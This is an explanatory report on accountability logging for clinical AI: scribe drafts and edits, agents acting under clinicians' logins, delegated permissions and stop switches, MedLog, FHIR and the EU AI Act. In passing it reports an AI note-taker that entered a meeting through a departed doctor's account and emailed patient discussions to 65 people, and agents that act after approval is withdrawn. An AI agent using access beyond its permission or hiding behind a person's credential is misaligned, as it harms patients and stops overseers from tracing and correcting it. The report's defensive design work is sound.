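*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the same institution, whose reasons for editing included accuracy, billing requirements and legal risk. Several had found words credited to the wrong speaker. One draft gave a patient a transplant that the patient's spouse had had, and another presented the doctor's diagnosis as something the patient had said. Correct logins cannot prevent these errors, because the misattribution is inside the note. Other clinicians complained that the AI turned their "possibly" into a firm diagnosis. That fits a wider comparison of drafts and final notes, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), in which clinicians' replacements added uncertainty more often than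 they removed it.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians mostly added text to the AI drafts, with a median of 50 words added and none deleted per note. Trainees produced 185 of the 248 notes, so a signed note could contain the words of both an AI and a trainee under a supervising consultant's authority. The additions suggest that the drafts left things out. *For the record*, a 2026 review, points out that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The review also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so checking is worthwhile even though it misses some errors.

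### Keeping the draft, the edits and the final text

A hospital that keeps only the signed note can't tell what the human contributed. Physicians in the Davis pilot reported a draft that wrongly told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain. If a physician corrected a draft like that before signing, the signed note alone wouldn't show the correction.

| What the doctor did | What the signed note alone shows | What the draft and signed note show together |
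|---|---|---|
| Deleted the aspirin line | A correct note | The AI made an error and the doctor caught it |
| Left the line in | The doctor advised aspirin | The AI made an error and the doctor signed it |
| Added the line to a correct draft | The doctor advised aspirin | The AI was right and the doctor introduced the aspirin |

From the signed note alone, no one can tell the second case from the third, although one calls for a better AI system or better checking and the other for a conversation with the doctor. The note doesn't show the first case at all, so the team that monitors the AI would never learn of the mistake.

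Software can find the differences between two saved texts, as the Irvine researchers did. Saving the edits as people make them also records who made each change and when, which matters if a trainee and a senior doctor both worked on the draft. An investigator will want to group related changes in different places. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change in the text that comes from a single intention of the clinician, so changing a dose in both the plan and the summary is one atomic edit. The intention is inferred from the text, though, and the record should keep the raw versions so that people can check it.

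The text takes up very little storage. The 248 final notes from the emergency department came to 327,577 characters, or about 1,300 each. A million notes of that length would need roughly 1.3 gigabytes, and keeping a draft of each would about double that. Audio needs far more. A 15-minute consultation recorded at 32 kilobits per second takes 3.6 megabytes, so a million of them would need 3,600 gigabytes. The recordings would also contain everything the patient said, including things neither the patient nor the doctor wanted in the chart.

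Legal exposure is the larger drawback. Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, an American firm that represents health systems, warn that keeping too many records creates risk in litigation. A lawyer for an injured patient could show that the doctor signed a draft without changing a word, or could point to an early version that contained the right diagnosis. One of the two, Alaap Shah, recommends putting clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, setting a retention policy for drafts, and keeping system logs and confidence scores in separate technical files.

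Their clients are the hospitals, and their advice favours a clean record. But drafts can protect a doctor. Without one, a doctor who corrected nine errors and missed the tenth looks the same as a doctor who read nothing. A hospital that destroyed every draft at signing would also be unable to investigate a run of errors by its AI system. A sensible compromise is to keep the draft outside the chart, link it to the signed note, restrict who can open it, and set a deletion date late enough to cover complaints. The hospital should take legal advice on that date before the first dispute, because deleting drafts after one has begun could look like concealment.

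If managers count edits, doctors may also make trivial ones, such as changing "patient" to "pt" before signing, to avoid criticism for unedited drafts. Managers could spot this in the saved texts, but if they looked only at a percentage, the doctor would get credit for editing.

### When an AI agent works inside a clinician's account

Besides drafting text for a clinician to read, an AI agent can look up results, fill in forms, book appointments and call other programs, deciding the steps as it goes. It needs access to the record system to do this, and the quickest way to provide that access is to let it use a clinician's account.

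Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that once an agent uses a person's credential, no later log can distinguish its actions from that person's. The effect resembles a borrowed login, but the methods for detecting shared logins work less well. An observer at the computer would see nobody typing. The doctor may be on shift and logged in, so the schedule and locations match. Very fast sequences of actions may reveal an agent, but a single order placed by one looks like any other row in the log.

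Nobody has published an inspection of hospitals' systems for 2026, which would be the surest evidence of how they handle this. Imprivata, a vendor, surveyed 250 US health care leaders and published the results on September 15, 2026. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, examines them. About 28% of respondents said their organisations already had AI agents in production, and 44% said they were piloting them. For clinical work, 35% ran agents under what Imprivata calls delegated clinical identity, 16% relied only on service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, and 46% used a mixture.

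These figures need caution for reasons besides the vendor's interest in the result. Brinsa notes that the report gives no response rate, recruitment method or questionnaire. The three answers add up to 97%, but only 72% of organisations had agents in production or in a pilot. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter were describing something they had not yet tried. "Delegated clinical identity" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent logs in as the doctor, so the log doesn't show the agent, or that it carries a permission naming both itself and the doctor. The survey is fair evidence that agents often act with clinicians' authority, but it is a poor guide to how many are invisible in the log.

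Brinsa recounts that in September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an Ontario hospital's online meeting about liver patients. It got in through the calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. No hacking was needed because the physician still had access that should have been removed.

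### A separate identity and an expiring permission

The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and let it act for a clinician only within stated limits. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains how software can identify both the clinician and the agent. When a program asks another system for access, it presents a token, a small piece of data that the other system can verify. An ordinary token may name only Dr A, but a delegated token can add an "actor" field naming the agent, so the record system can log both.

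The permission should specify what the agent may do, for which patient and for how long. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that permission for one step doesn't imply permission for the next. An agent could be allowed to read a patient's notes without being able to send them anywhere, or to draft an order without being able to place it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe a strict version called zero standing privilege, in which an agent receives access when a task begins and loses it when the task ends. Under that rule, the Ontario note-taker would have lost access after its first meeting.

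In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, an agent's credentials last only minutes. Expiry alone isn't enough if the agent is already doing harm, so the system also checks a stop switch before every action, which lets staff halt the agent between actions. The agent proves its identity through the connection it uses, so it can't impersonate something else by putting another name in a request. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that is building this product, and they describe how it works but don't measure its performance.

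Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may queue a message while it has a doctor's approval and send it after the doctor has withdrawn that approval. The system should therefore check the permission again when the agent acts. For example, Dr A might ask an agent to prepare a discharge, then learn that the patient has a fever and cancel it. If the agent still books the transport ten minutes later, the log may show that Dr A approved the booking but omit the cancellation.

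The record should separately identify the agent that acted, the user who asked it to, and the responsible person. The user and the responsible person are often the same, but they differ when a nurse asks an agent to draft an order that only Dr A can sign.

The chain gets longer when one agent passes work to another, such as a program that checks for drug interactions. Otsuka and colleagues say that each hand-over must narrow the permission, so that a helper can't end up with powers the doctor never gave. They also find that OAuth, the common standard for such permissions, handles a single hand-over well but has no adequate way to follow several in a row. Until that improves, a hospital would do well to let agents pass on clinical work only once, or to make each agent get its permission directly from the record system.

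Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that checking every action slows it down, that each running agent needs extra software, and that if the checking system fails, it blocks everything. A blocked agent is tolerable for drafting orders, because staff can type the order themselves, but not for deterioration alerts. A hospital should let an alert through even when the system can't confirm which program sent it, and mark the entry as unconfirmed.

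### Prepare and sign: the rule for controlled drugs

US law has separated preparing an electronic prescription for controlled drugs from signing it since 2010, when the government issued the rules in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*. CustomsMobile's *Requirements for creating a controlled substance prescription* allows the prescriber "or his agent" to enter the data, but only the prescriber, whose licence is at stake, may sign. The word "agent" here predates AI agents and means a person, such as a nurse or an assistant.

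Signing a prescription takes two credentials of different kinds, such as a password and a separate device (a hard token). According to the Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Fed Requirements*, the prescriber must keep sole possession of the token and must not share the password or let anyone else use either one to sign. A colleague who finds the prescriber's session open can prepare a prescription but can't sign it without both credentials.

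Two further details are worth copying. Under eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*, the prescriber signs from a list of prescriptions for a single patient. This stops a tired doctor from approving a whole ward's prescriptions at once, which would be tempting if AI agents produced them by the dozen. Under eCFR's *Requirements for establishing logical access control*, no one person in a hospital can decide who has the power to sign. Two people must approve the list of permitted prescribers, which then goes to a separate part of the organisation.

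Two proofs of identity establish who signed a prescription but not whether that person read it, and the simulation of patient messages gives good reason to doubt that everyone would. A prescriber can also break the rule by giving someone else both the token and the PIN. The full procedure suits orders that could kill a patient, and an ordinary badge tap is enough for most others.

### An order with three actors

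This invented case applies the same model to a drug that is not controlled but is dangerous in the wrong dose. At 22:30, Dr A asks an ordering agent to draft an order to treat a patient's low blood potassium. For one hour, the agent may draft orders for that patient only, but may not place them.

| Time | Who acted | Proof of identity | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:40 | order-agent, for dr.a | The agent's own credential, valid until 23:30 | Version 1 drafted: potassium chloride 40 mmol by mouth |
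| 22:46 | nurse.c | Badge | Version 1 checked and returned: patient is fasting before surgery |
| 22:51 | dr.a | Badge | Version 2 written: 20 mmol into a vein over two hours |
| 22:52 | dr.a | Badge and PIN | Version 2 signed |

Anyone who reads these rows can see what the AI suggested, that the nurse caught the problem, and that Dr A chose the new treatment and is responsible for it. Without the nurse's row, Dr A would get the credit for noticing the problem. The monitoring team also learns that the agent ignored a fasting instruction.

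If the agent had worked inside Dr A's account, the first row would read "dr.a, version 1 drafted", and a reviewer would conclude that Dr A had ordered tablets for a fasting patient and needed a nurse to point out the problem. The agent's mistake would count against the doctor, and the agent's error rate would look lower than it was.

The log needs version numbers as well as names. The nurse checked version 1, but Dr A signed version 2, which no second person has checked yet. If the log recorded only "checked by nurse.c" and "signed by dr.a", it would look as if two people had approved the infusion. This false double-checking can happen even when everyone uses their own login. The system should cancel a check whenever someone changes the order, and ask the nurse to check again before giving the drug.

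If Dr A is called to an emergency before signing, the draft stays pending. The agent's permission lapses at 23:30, so it can't revise the order on its own when the next blood result arrives. A colleague, Dr B, can open the draft, read the nurse's comment, and sign with a badge and PIN. The log would then list Dr B as accountable for the order and Dr A as having requested the draft.

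## Choosing what to log for each AI recommendation and response

The potassium order left four log rows that named an agent, a nurse and a doctor. A hospital can't design a new table for each AI product it buys, so it has to decide in advance which facts every system will save when a recommendation appears and someone responds. The most developed published design is MedLog, the separate AI log that Noori and colleagues propose. It describes models in detail but includes little about people, so a ward would need to add several fields.

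### What a MedLog record contains

MedLog is modeled on syslog, the protocol that networked computers use to report events to a central server in a common format. Each time a person or program runs an AI model, the system creates a record with nine fields. The right-hand column is based on a program that scores every patient on the invented ward once an hour.

| MedLog field | What it holds | For the 02:10 alert |
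|---|---|---|
| Header | Record number, times, server | The record number and the time of scoring |
| Model instance | Model, version, links to its documentation | The version of the deterioration model |
| User identity | The program or person that ran the model | The hourly scoring program |
| Target identity | The patient or claim that the output concerns | Patient 3342 |
| Inputs | Data or prompts that the model received | Vital signs, including the odd reading |
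| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved documents, reasoning traces, uncertainty estimates | How much each vital sign raised the score |
| Outputs | What the model produced for people to read | The risk score and the alert |
| Outcomes | Later clinical actions and results | The vital signs entered at 02:14 |
| User feedback | Ratings, comments and responses | The dismissal |

Software builds the record from a series of messages. It sends the first message, with the first five fields, when the model starts to run. Later messages refer to the same record and add the remaining fields. If the model crashes, the log still shows that a run started, and the software can add an outcome to the record days later.

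Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, an early version of the technical rules, lets software add these messages to a record but not edit them. It also defines a separate message, with its own timestamp, for content shown to a person. On the invented ward, the log could hold both the scoring of patient 3342 at 02:00 and the nurse's first view of the result at 02:10.

### Why the "user" is often a program

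In MedLog, the user is the person or program that ran the model. The log must at least identify the program that called the model, and Noori and colleagues want it to also list the people further up the chain of requests when possible. This works well for a drafted letter, because the doctor who asks for the draft usually reads it too. But nobody asks for a deterioration alert, so its user is the scoring program. That entry is correct, but it doesn't help an investigator find out who dismissed the alert.

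The early specification requires a user identity in the opening message but lists no separate one for the feedback message. A hospital that wanted a name in the feedback would have to choose to add it.

When MedLog identifies a clinician, it uses an identifier from the health record, which on a ward comes from the session. The outcomes field can also include traces from the ordinary audit log. At 02:10, both would put Dr A's name into MedLog. An investigator might then find Dr A's name in two logs and treat this as independent confirmation, although the second log had copied the name from the first.

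Noori and colleagues accept that the detail recorded about users will vary between settings and will be harder to capture for inpatient teams. However, none of the nine fields records the system's confidence that a user's name is correct.

### What the four deployments tested

| Place | What the AI did | Days | Patients | MedLog records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
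| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a fingertip sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for a report on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted which patients would miss appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The pilots are good evidence that hospitals can log AI on very different scales. In Bern the model recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes, which produced more than 1,000 records per patient. The log showed a problem that no one at the bedside could have seen. Among patients who went on to have circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the age of the last lactate test rose from under two hours to over 22 hours. A doctor might have thought the falling score meant the patient was improving, when it only meant that the data were old. A useful record therefore needs the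 age of each input as well as its value.

Clinicians also ordered more lactate tests after an alarm. They tested 74% of patients within four hours, against 60% in comparison periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the alarm caused the test, because a doctor may have noticed the same deterioration independently.

None of these findings depends on who responded, so the Bern team could have reached them even if every recorded name was wrong. The New York and San Diego systems had no bedside response to attribute. Only the Vietnamese pilot recorded clinicians' judgements of individual alerts, and it avoided the difficulty a ward would face in identifying who responded. The system sent its severity alerts to a designated study clinician who wasn't treating the patients, and the analysis of responses covered only 06:00 to 16:00, when study clinicians were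 available. The four deployments therefore don't show whether MedLog would name the right person at a shared computer at night.

### A full record of the 02:10 alert

In the hypothetical record below, the ward has adopted a badge check for deterioration alerts. Dr A's session is still open, and the nurse taps a badge to dismiss the alert. The right-hand column shows which fields come from MedLog and which are additions that would make the record useful for accountability.

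| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Ward deterioration model 3.2, run at 02:00:03 by the hourly scoring program | MedLog: header, model, user |
| Patient | 3342 | MedLog: target |
| Inputs | Links to six vital signs, with the age of each | MedLog: inputs; the ages are an addition |
| Output | High risk, score 0.81 (alert threshold 0.60) | MedLog: outputs |
| Time shown | 02:10:05, ward computer 4 | MedLog specification; the computer is an addition |
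| Session owner | dr.a | Addition |
| Performer | nurse.c | Addition |
| Identity evidence | Badge tap at 02:10:22 | Addition |
| Responsible person | nurse.c, under the ward's alert rule | Addition |
| Response | Dismissed at 02:10:23 | MedLog: feedback |
| Reason | Reading looks wrong | MedLog: feedback |
| Display to response | 18 seconds | Addition, calculated |
| Later action | 02:14, nurse.c entered new vital signs at another computer | MedLog: outcomes |

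The log needs separate fields for the session owner and the performer, because a single field could record that Dr A's session was open or that the nurse responded, but not both.

A written rule determines the responsible person. On this ward, whoever dismisses a deterioration alert is responsible for the dismissal unless they have passed the alert to a doctor. Software that took the name from the session would record Dr A, and software that took it from the patient's chart might do the same if Dr A was the patient's doctor that night. Dr A is responsible for the patient's treatment, but can't fairly be held responsible for a dismissal that nobody reported.

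"Time shown" records when the alert appeared, and the badge identifies the person who responded, but neither establishes who saw the alert. Someone else may have opened the chart, read the warning and walked away before the nurse arrived. If nobody responds, the record should keep the display time and leave the response empty, because an alert that staff ignored is different from one that never appeared.

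The 18 seconds is the difference between two recorded times, so both must come from the same clock. If the ward computer timed the alert and ran 20 seconds ahead of the server that timed the response, the nurse would seem to have responded before seeing the alert. The record should keep both original times so that someone can correct such an error.

### Evidence of identity

The identity evidence field states how the system knew the performer and when it last checked. The same dismissal could leave quite different evidence:

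| What the system has | Performer | Identity evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's badge tap, one second before the response | nurse.c | Badge tap, 02:10:22 |
| Only Dr A's session, opened at 01:23 | Unknown | Session of dr.a, opened 47 minutes earlier |
| Only the ward's generic account | Unknown | Generic account, no person identified |
| The nurse's own statement the next morning | nurse.c | Statement by nurse.c, 09:15, added by the ward manager |

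Most systems today would fill the second row with Dr A's name, and nobody could later tell this guess from a name backed by good evidence. In the earlier worked example, 200 responses were logged under Dr A's name, of which Dr A made 140. Suppose Dr A tapped a badge for 130 of the 200, and the other 70 were linked to Dr A only by an old session. Dr A made ten of those 70 and colleagues made 60, so filling in Dr A's name would be wrong for 60 of them. Marking all 70 "unknown" leaves 130 sound entries and 70 visible gaps.

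If a session's owner last proved their identity 47 minutes ago, the session is still weak evidence of who is using the computer, so the record should include the owner and the time since that proof. The hospital can then decide later what time limit to apply. Observers at workstations could inform that decision by checking how often someone other than the session owner is using the computer one minute, ten minutes and an hour after the last proof of identity. If the system saved only a verdict such as "verified", nobody could apply a stricter standard to old entries.

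Noori and colleagues recommend a similar approach to outcomes, in which each link between an AI output and a later event is graded by the strength of its evidence, because a test that follows an alert may have had another cause. The name on a response should also carry a grade for the strength of the evidence that this person made it.

If the log allows "unknown" in place of a name, staff who want to avoid blame could stop tapping their badges, and the hospital would lose names it now has. The hospital can watch for this by counting the unknowns on each ward. A sudden rise may also mean a broken badge reader, so someone should check the equipment before suspecting the staff. A tap proves only that a badge was there, and a colleague may have borrowed it, so the field should read "badge tap" and not "identity confirmed".

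### Reasons short enough to be true

A reason for an override is most useful when the person could know it at that point and had time to give it. In the Vietnamese pilot, 1,105 of the 3,406 records had a clinician's annotation. Researchers sorted the feedback on alerts into true progression of the disease, an unexplained alert, recovery, and an infection caught in hospital. These four categories were enough for them to see that clinicians more often attributed alerts to true severity as patients moved into the worst stage.

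A list for deterioration alerts could be as short:

- Reading looks wrong
- Already being treated
- Patient seen, no concern
- Other, or no time to say

The last option lets a nurse in an emergency answer truthfully. Without it, the nurse would probably pick whichever reason was nearest the cursor, and the monitoring team would count it as a clinical judgement. A compulsory text box has the same weakness, because staff can usually get past it by typing a full stop. Free text should be available but optional. The nurse at 02:10 might add "finger probe loose", and the hospital would then know to check the probe.

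The list of reasons also needs to separate causes that have different remedies. The barcode systems did not do this, because they had a catch-all reason for failed scans. If most of a ward's dismissals fall under one reason, the hospital should ask staff what they mean by it and perhaps split it.

The reason a clinician records may later prove wrong. For one patient in the Vietnamese pilot, the clinician had dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. The researchers could find these alerts only because the log had kept the clinician's original view alongside what happened next. If a hospital lets staff overwrite a reason after the outcome is known, it will lose the cases it could learn most from.

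### Protecting the record

**Tamper evidence.** Write-once messages stop ordinary software from editing a record, but an administrator who controls the database might still be able to. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. Each new row stores a hash of the row before it, which is a short code calculated from that row's text. Changing even one letter produces a different code, so if someone later changes "nurse.c" to "dr.a" in the 02:10 row, that row no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

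The administrator could recalculate every later code too, so the hospital should regularly send the latest code to somebody outside the IT department. The chain preserves whatever the system wrote, including mistakes such as recording Dr A at 02:10. Corrections should therefore be new rows that point to the original, like the ward manager's entry at 09:15.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, includes integrity and authenticity among the principles in its non-binding guide to AI logs. It uses "authenticity" to mean that the system itself wrote the record and that no unauthorised user has altered it. A record can meet both principles and still name the wrong nurse if nurses share a login.

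**Retention.** Noori and colleagues estimate that a full MedLog system could need gigabytes to terabytes of storage a day in each hospital. Prompts, images and reasoning traces take up nearly all of that space, and names, times and responses take up very little. At one kilobyte each, the 2.9 million New York records from all eight months would fit into about three gigabytes.

Noori and colleagues suggest storing links to clinical data instead of copies, as the Bern team did, to save space and protect privacy. The links have to keep working when the hospital changes its systems. Bern moved to a new data management system in 2024 and had to match its data to the model's inputs again. A link should also lead to the value that the model read, even if someone later corrects the chart.

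They also suggest tracing everything during a pilot or after an update, then keeping detailed traces for only a sample of events. Sampling suits a team that wants to know how a model behaves on average, but not an inquiry into one patient, because a 10% sample would miss the 02:10 alert nine times out of ten. For alerts that need an accountable response, the hospital should keep the short record every time and sample only the bulky parts. It should keep the short record for as long as a patient could bring a claim, which may be years.

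**Access.** These records hold patients' data and a minute-by-minute account of what staff did. Noori and colleagues call for role-based access, a record of who reads the log, and strong clinician representation on the body that governs the log. The team that monitors the model can usually work with roles such as "nurse" or "doctor" instead of names. An investigator who needs a name should give a reason, which the system saves.

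The amount logged should be proportional to the risk. The missed-appointment model in New York doesn't need a record of who responded or how their identity was verified, because no one responds to individual predictions. For a drafted letter, the log needs the draft, the final text and the signer. The full record is justified for alerts where a wrong dismissal could kill a patient. Even then, the software should write the log in the background so that slow logging can't delay the alert.

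Noori and colleagues acknowledge that MedLog can't capture a clinician's use of a consumer chatbot on a personal phone. If a hospital makes its official tool tedious to use, some staff may turn to their phones instead.

### Whether health data standards can carry the fields

A record that only one vendor's software can read is of little use after the hospital changes vendor. HL7, the main standards body for health data, publishes a common exchange format called FHIR, which has two relevant kinds of record. An AuditEvent describes something that happened in a computer system, such as a user opening a chart. A Provenance record describes who and what contributed to a piece of data. Both can list several people or devices with different roles.

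| Field | Place in FHIR |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Provenance participant of the device type |
| Performer | Participant with the role of performer |
| Person on whose behalf someone acted | Provenance has a field for this |
| Session owner | A further participant, with a role that the hospital defines |
| Time of the response | Both have fields for when the event occurred |
| Identity evidence | No standard field; needs an extension |
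| Reason for an override | Needs an agreed list of codes |
| Unknown performer | A standard marker for missing data, with "unknown" as one of its values |

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development, covers the model's name and version, the prompts and patient data it received, and human review. A January 2026 version also lists multiple actors, "including the human", with their roles and a link to FHIR's Provenance resource.

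FHIR can therefore hold nearly all of the 02:10 record. The risk is in extensions, the extra fields that a hospital defines for itself, because receiving software can usually ignore any it doesn't recognise. If a hospital recorded Dr A as the performer and used an extension to explain that the session was 47 minutes old, another system might drop the explanation and keep the name. It is safer to record the performer as "unknown" and list Dr A as the session owner. Then a system that ignores the extension loses some detail but doesn't gain a false name.

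An older ASTM standard for health audit logs specifies secure, automatic, time-stamped logs that independently record the user's identity and location. A hospital can record the location by logging where the computer is, but it needs evidence besides the login session to record the user's identity independently.

### What the law requires

Laws on logins and logs rarely require a hospital to name the person who reviewed an AI output.

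| Rule | What it requires | Must the record name the reviewer of an AI output? |
|---|---|---|
| US health data rules (HIPAA) | A unique identifier for each user, and records of system activity | No |
| US certification of record systems | Exportable feedback on decision support, including the user | For guideline-based prompts, not for predictive AI |
| US drug manufacturing rules | Actions that the factory can trace to one individual | For second-person reviews, in factories only |
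| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs for high-risk AI | Only for remote biometric identification |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee and override the AI | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the logs for at least six months | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals assign competent overseers and keep the logs | No |
| European Health Data Space | Logs of who accessed a patient's data | No |

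HIPAA requires a US hospital to give every user a unique name or number, which rules out generic accounts for work in patients' records. The hospital must also be able to record and examine activity in its systems and verify the identity of people who seek access. Automatic logoff is "addressable", so a hospital can use a reasonable alternative if it documents why. The invented hospital could meet these requirements and still log the 02:10 dismissal under Dr A, because they cover accounts and access and don't require it to check who made each entry.

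In January 2025 the US health department proposed a revision that would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures and would generally require two different proofs of identity at login. This would make a password harder to lend, but it would do little to stop someone from using a session that is already open.

**Certification.** ONC's rules for certified record systems come closest to what a ward needs. When a system shows a prompt based on clinical guidelines, it must be able to export users' feedback along with the prompt, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The "user" is again the account. The rule leaves out predictive models, so it wouldn't cover the deterioration alert. In December 2025 ONC proposed to cut back its certification criteria, including what vendors must disclose about their AI models. A hospital should check whether this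 proposal and the HIPAA one have become final before it relies on either set of rules in a contract.

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a stricter view of shared logins in drug manufacturing. Under its 2018 guidance on data integrity, a factory doesn't meet manufacturing rules if staff share a login, because the login doesn't identify a unique individual. The guidance allows shared accounts that can only read data, but not shared accounts for actions such as a second person's review. These rules don't bind hospital wards, but a ward makes the same distinction when it keeps a shared chart visible and has staff tap a badge before entering anything.

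The EU AI Act's strictest duties fall on AI that it classes as high-risk. In health care this mainly means AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and systems that triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the system works. It requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, so it doesn't require a log of deterioration alerts to identify the nurse who verified them.

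The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, and disregard or override its output. It also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a deterioration alert must therefore give the nurse a way to dismiss it, but needn't record which nurse dismissed it.

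Article 19 makes providers keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same duty to organisations that use the AI. A hospital must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and inform staff before using high-risk AI at work. Assigning people to oversee an alert doesn't record who answered it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a privacy professionals' association, argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight and the evidence should include a named reviewer. This is sensible advice, but Article 26 doesn't require it.

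AESIA's guide goes a little further than the Act by listing the identity of "the user or system that logged the event" among the usual contents of a log. At 02:10, Dr A's account would fit that description.

Hospitals have longer to prepare than they expected. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation didn't amend the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26, but two of its other provisions could weaken them for hospitals:

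- The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify the cases. Medical device law is in the group that it can consider, so the logging duty for an alert system might shrink before it ever applies. Article 26 is outside that range, so the hospital's own duties would remain.
- A grace period covers AI systems of a type and model already on the market before the duties begin. A vendor can go on selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities come under a separate deadline, so a public hospital should take advice on which one applies.

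The delay may also leave some patients with a right that hospitals can't easily honour. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, argues that the Act's right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions has applied since August 2, 2026, although the logs that could support an explanation are not yet compulsory. The right covers Annex III uses, so if Mahale is right, a patient placed low in an emergency queue by an AI system could ask why before the vendor had any duty to log the reason. The paper is a single author's draft, and a court might read the dates differently.

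The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on sharing health records, requires record systems to log who accessed a patient's data, which data they opened and when. Patients will be able to see that information. The duties begin in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in 2031 for categories such as test results and images. A patient who looked up the night of the alert would be told that Dr A opened the chart at 02:10, even if someone else had used Dr A's login.

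The law does not require the log to record the performer or the identity evidence, so a hospital that wants them has to require them in its contract with the vendor. The contract should also specify who holds the log. Article 26 covers only logs under the hospital's control, and the hospital may have none if the vendor runs the alert system on its own servers. The hospital should ask for regular exports in a standard format and, before buying, for a test in which one person responds to an alert in another person's open session.

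## Using the log to judge oversight and investigate harm

Once a hospital trusts the names in its log, managers will want to know whether staff check the AI's recommendations or just click past them. If a patient is harmed, an investigator will want to know who did what, and why. The log helps with both, but it is easy to infer too much from it.

### How long staff look before they respond

The clearest example of what response times can reveal comes from a health insurer. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a system at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, that flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match an accepted list for the diagnosis. A company doctor then signed the denial. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

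300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a review time that short is strong evidence that the Cigna doctors weren't considering the claims one by one. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off on 50 claims at a time took about 10 seconds.

Cigna replied that the system didn't use AI, that it sped up payments, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. Patients could still be billed, and some sued in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional, rather than software, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Response times would be an obvious way to check whether an insurer complies.

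Short response times on a ward are harder to interpret. A 200-word draft takes 50 seconds to read at a typical 240 words a minute, so a doctor who signs one after five seconds hasn't read it. But the nurse at 02:10 had just left the patient's bedside and could have sensibly rejected the alert in two seconds, having already thought about the patient's condition. Response time is therefore more useful for drafts, which contain something new to read, than for alerts about a patient the nurse has just examined.

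Long times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a screen can stay open while its user answers the phone. Suppose a doctor signs nine drafts after two seconds each and is interrupted during a tenth, which stays open for 10 minutes. The average is 62 seconds, which suggests careful review, although the doctor read at most one draft. A hospital should instead report the share of drafts signed faster than anyone could read them. It should also check whether software changes have affected response times. In the full record of the 02:10 alert, 17 of the 18 seconds passed before the nurse tapped the badge, and the nurse may have spent some of that time finding it. A ward that introduces badge checks will probably see its response times rise even if staff consider alerts no more carefully than before.

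Managers who set a minimum time will get longer times and little else, since staff can wait out a timer without reading.

### Edits, overrides and batches

The share of drafts that staff change has a similar weakness. In the simulation of patient messages, some doctors edited a faulty draft and left the error in. A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many people catch them. Airports do this by sometimes adding a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag.

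A hospital could plant errors in a training copy of its record system. Planting them in the live queue would be more realistic, but the software would have to stop every draft with a planted error from reaching a patient, and staff should know in advance that tests take place. The results are better for judging wards than individuals. A doctor who catches 15 of 20 planted errors scores 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 91%.

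**Override rates.** Only about one in five of the San Diego sepsis alerts was correct, so a nurse with perfect judgement would have overridden 80% of them. A nurse who clicked "no infection" on a random 80% of alerts would have the same rate. Per 100 alerts, on average:

| | Perfect judgement | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms overridden | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Correct alerts overridden | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
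| Override rate | 80% | 80% |

The careless nurse would miss 16 of 20 patients with sepsis, and the override rate would not show it. The hospital has to find out what happened to the patients and calculate the override rate separately for correct alerts and false alarms. Even then, it may count a correct alert as a false alarm if a nurse calls a doctor early and treatment keeps the patient from deteriorating.

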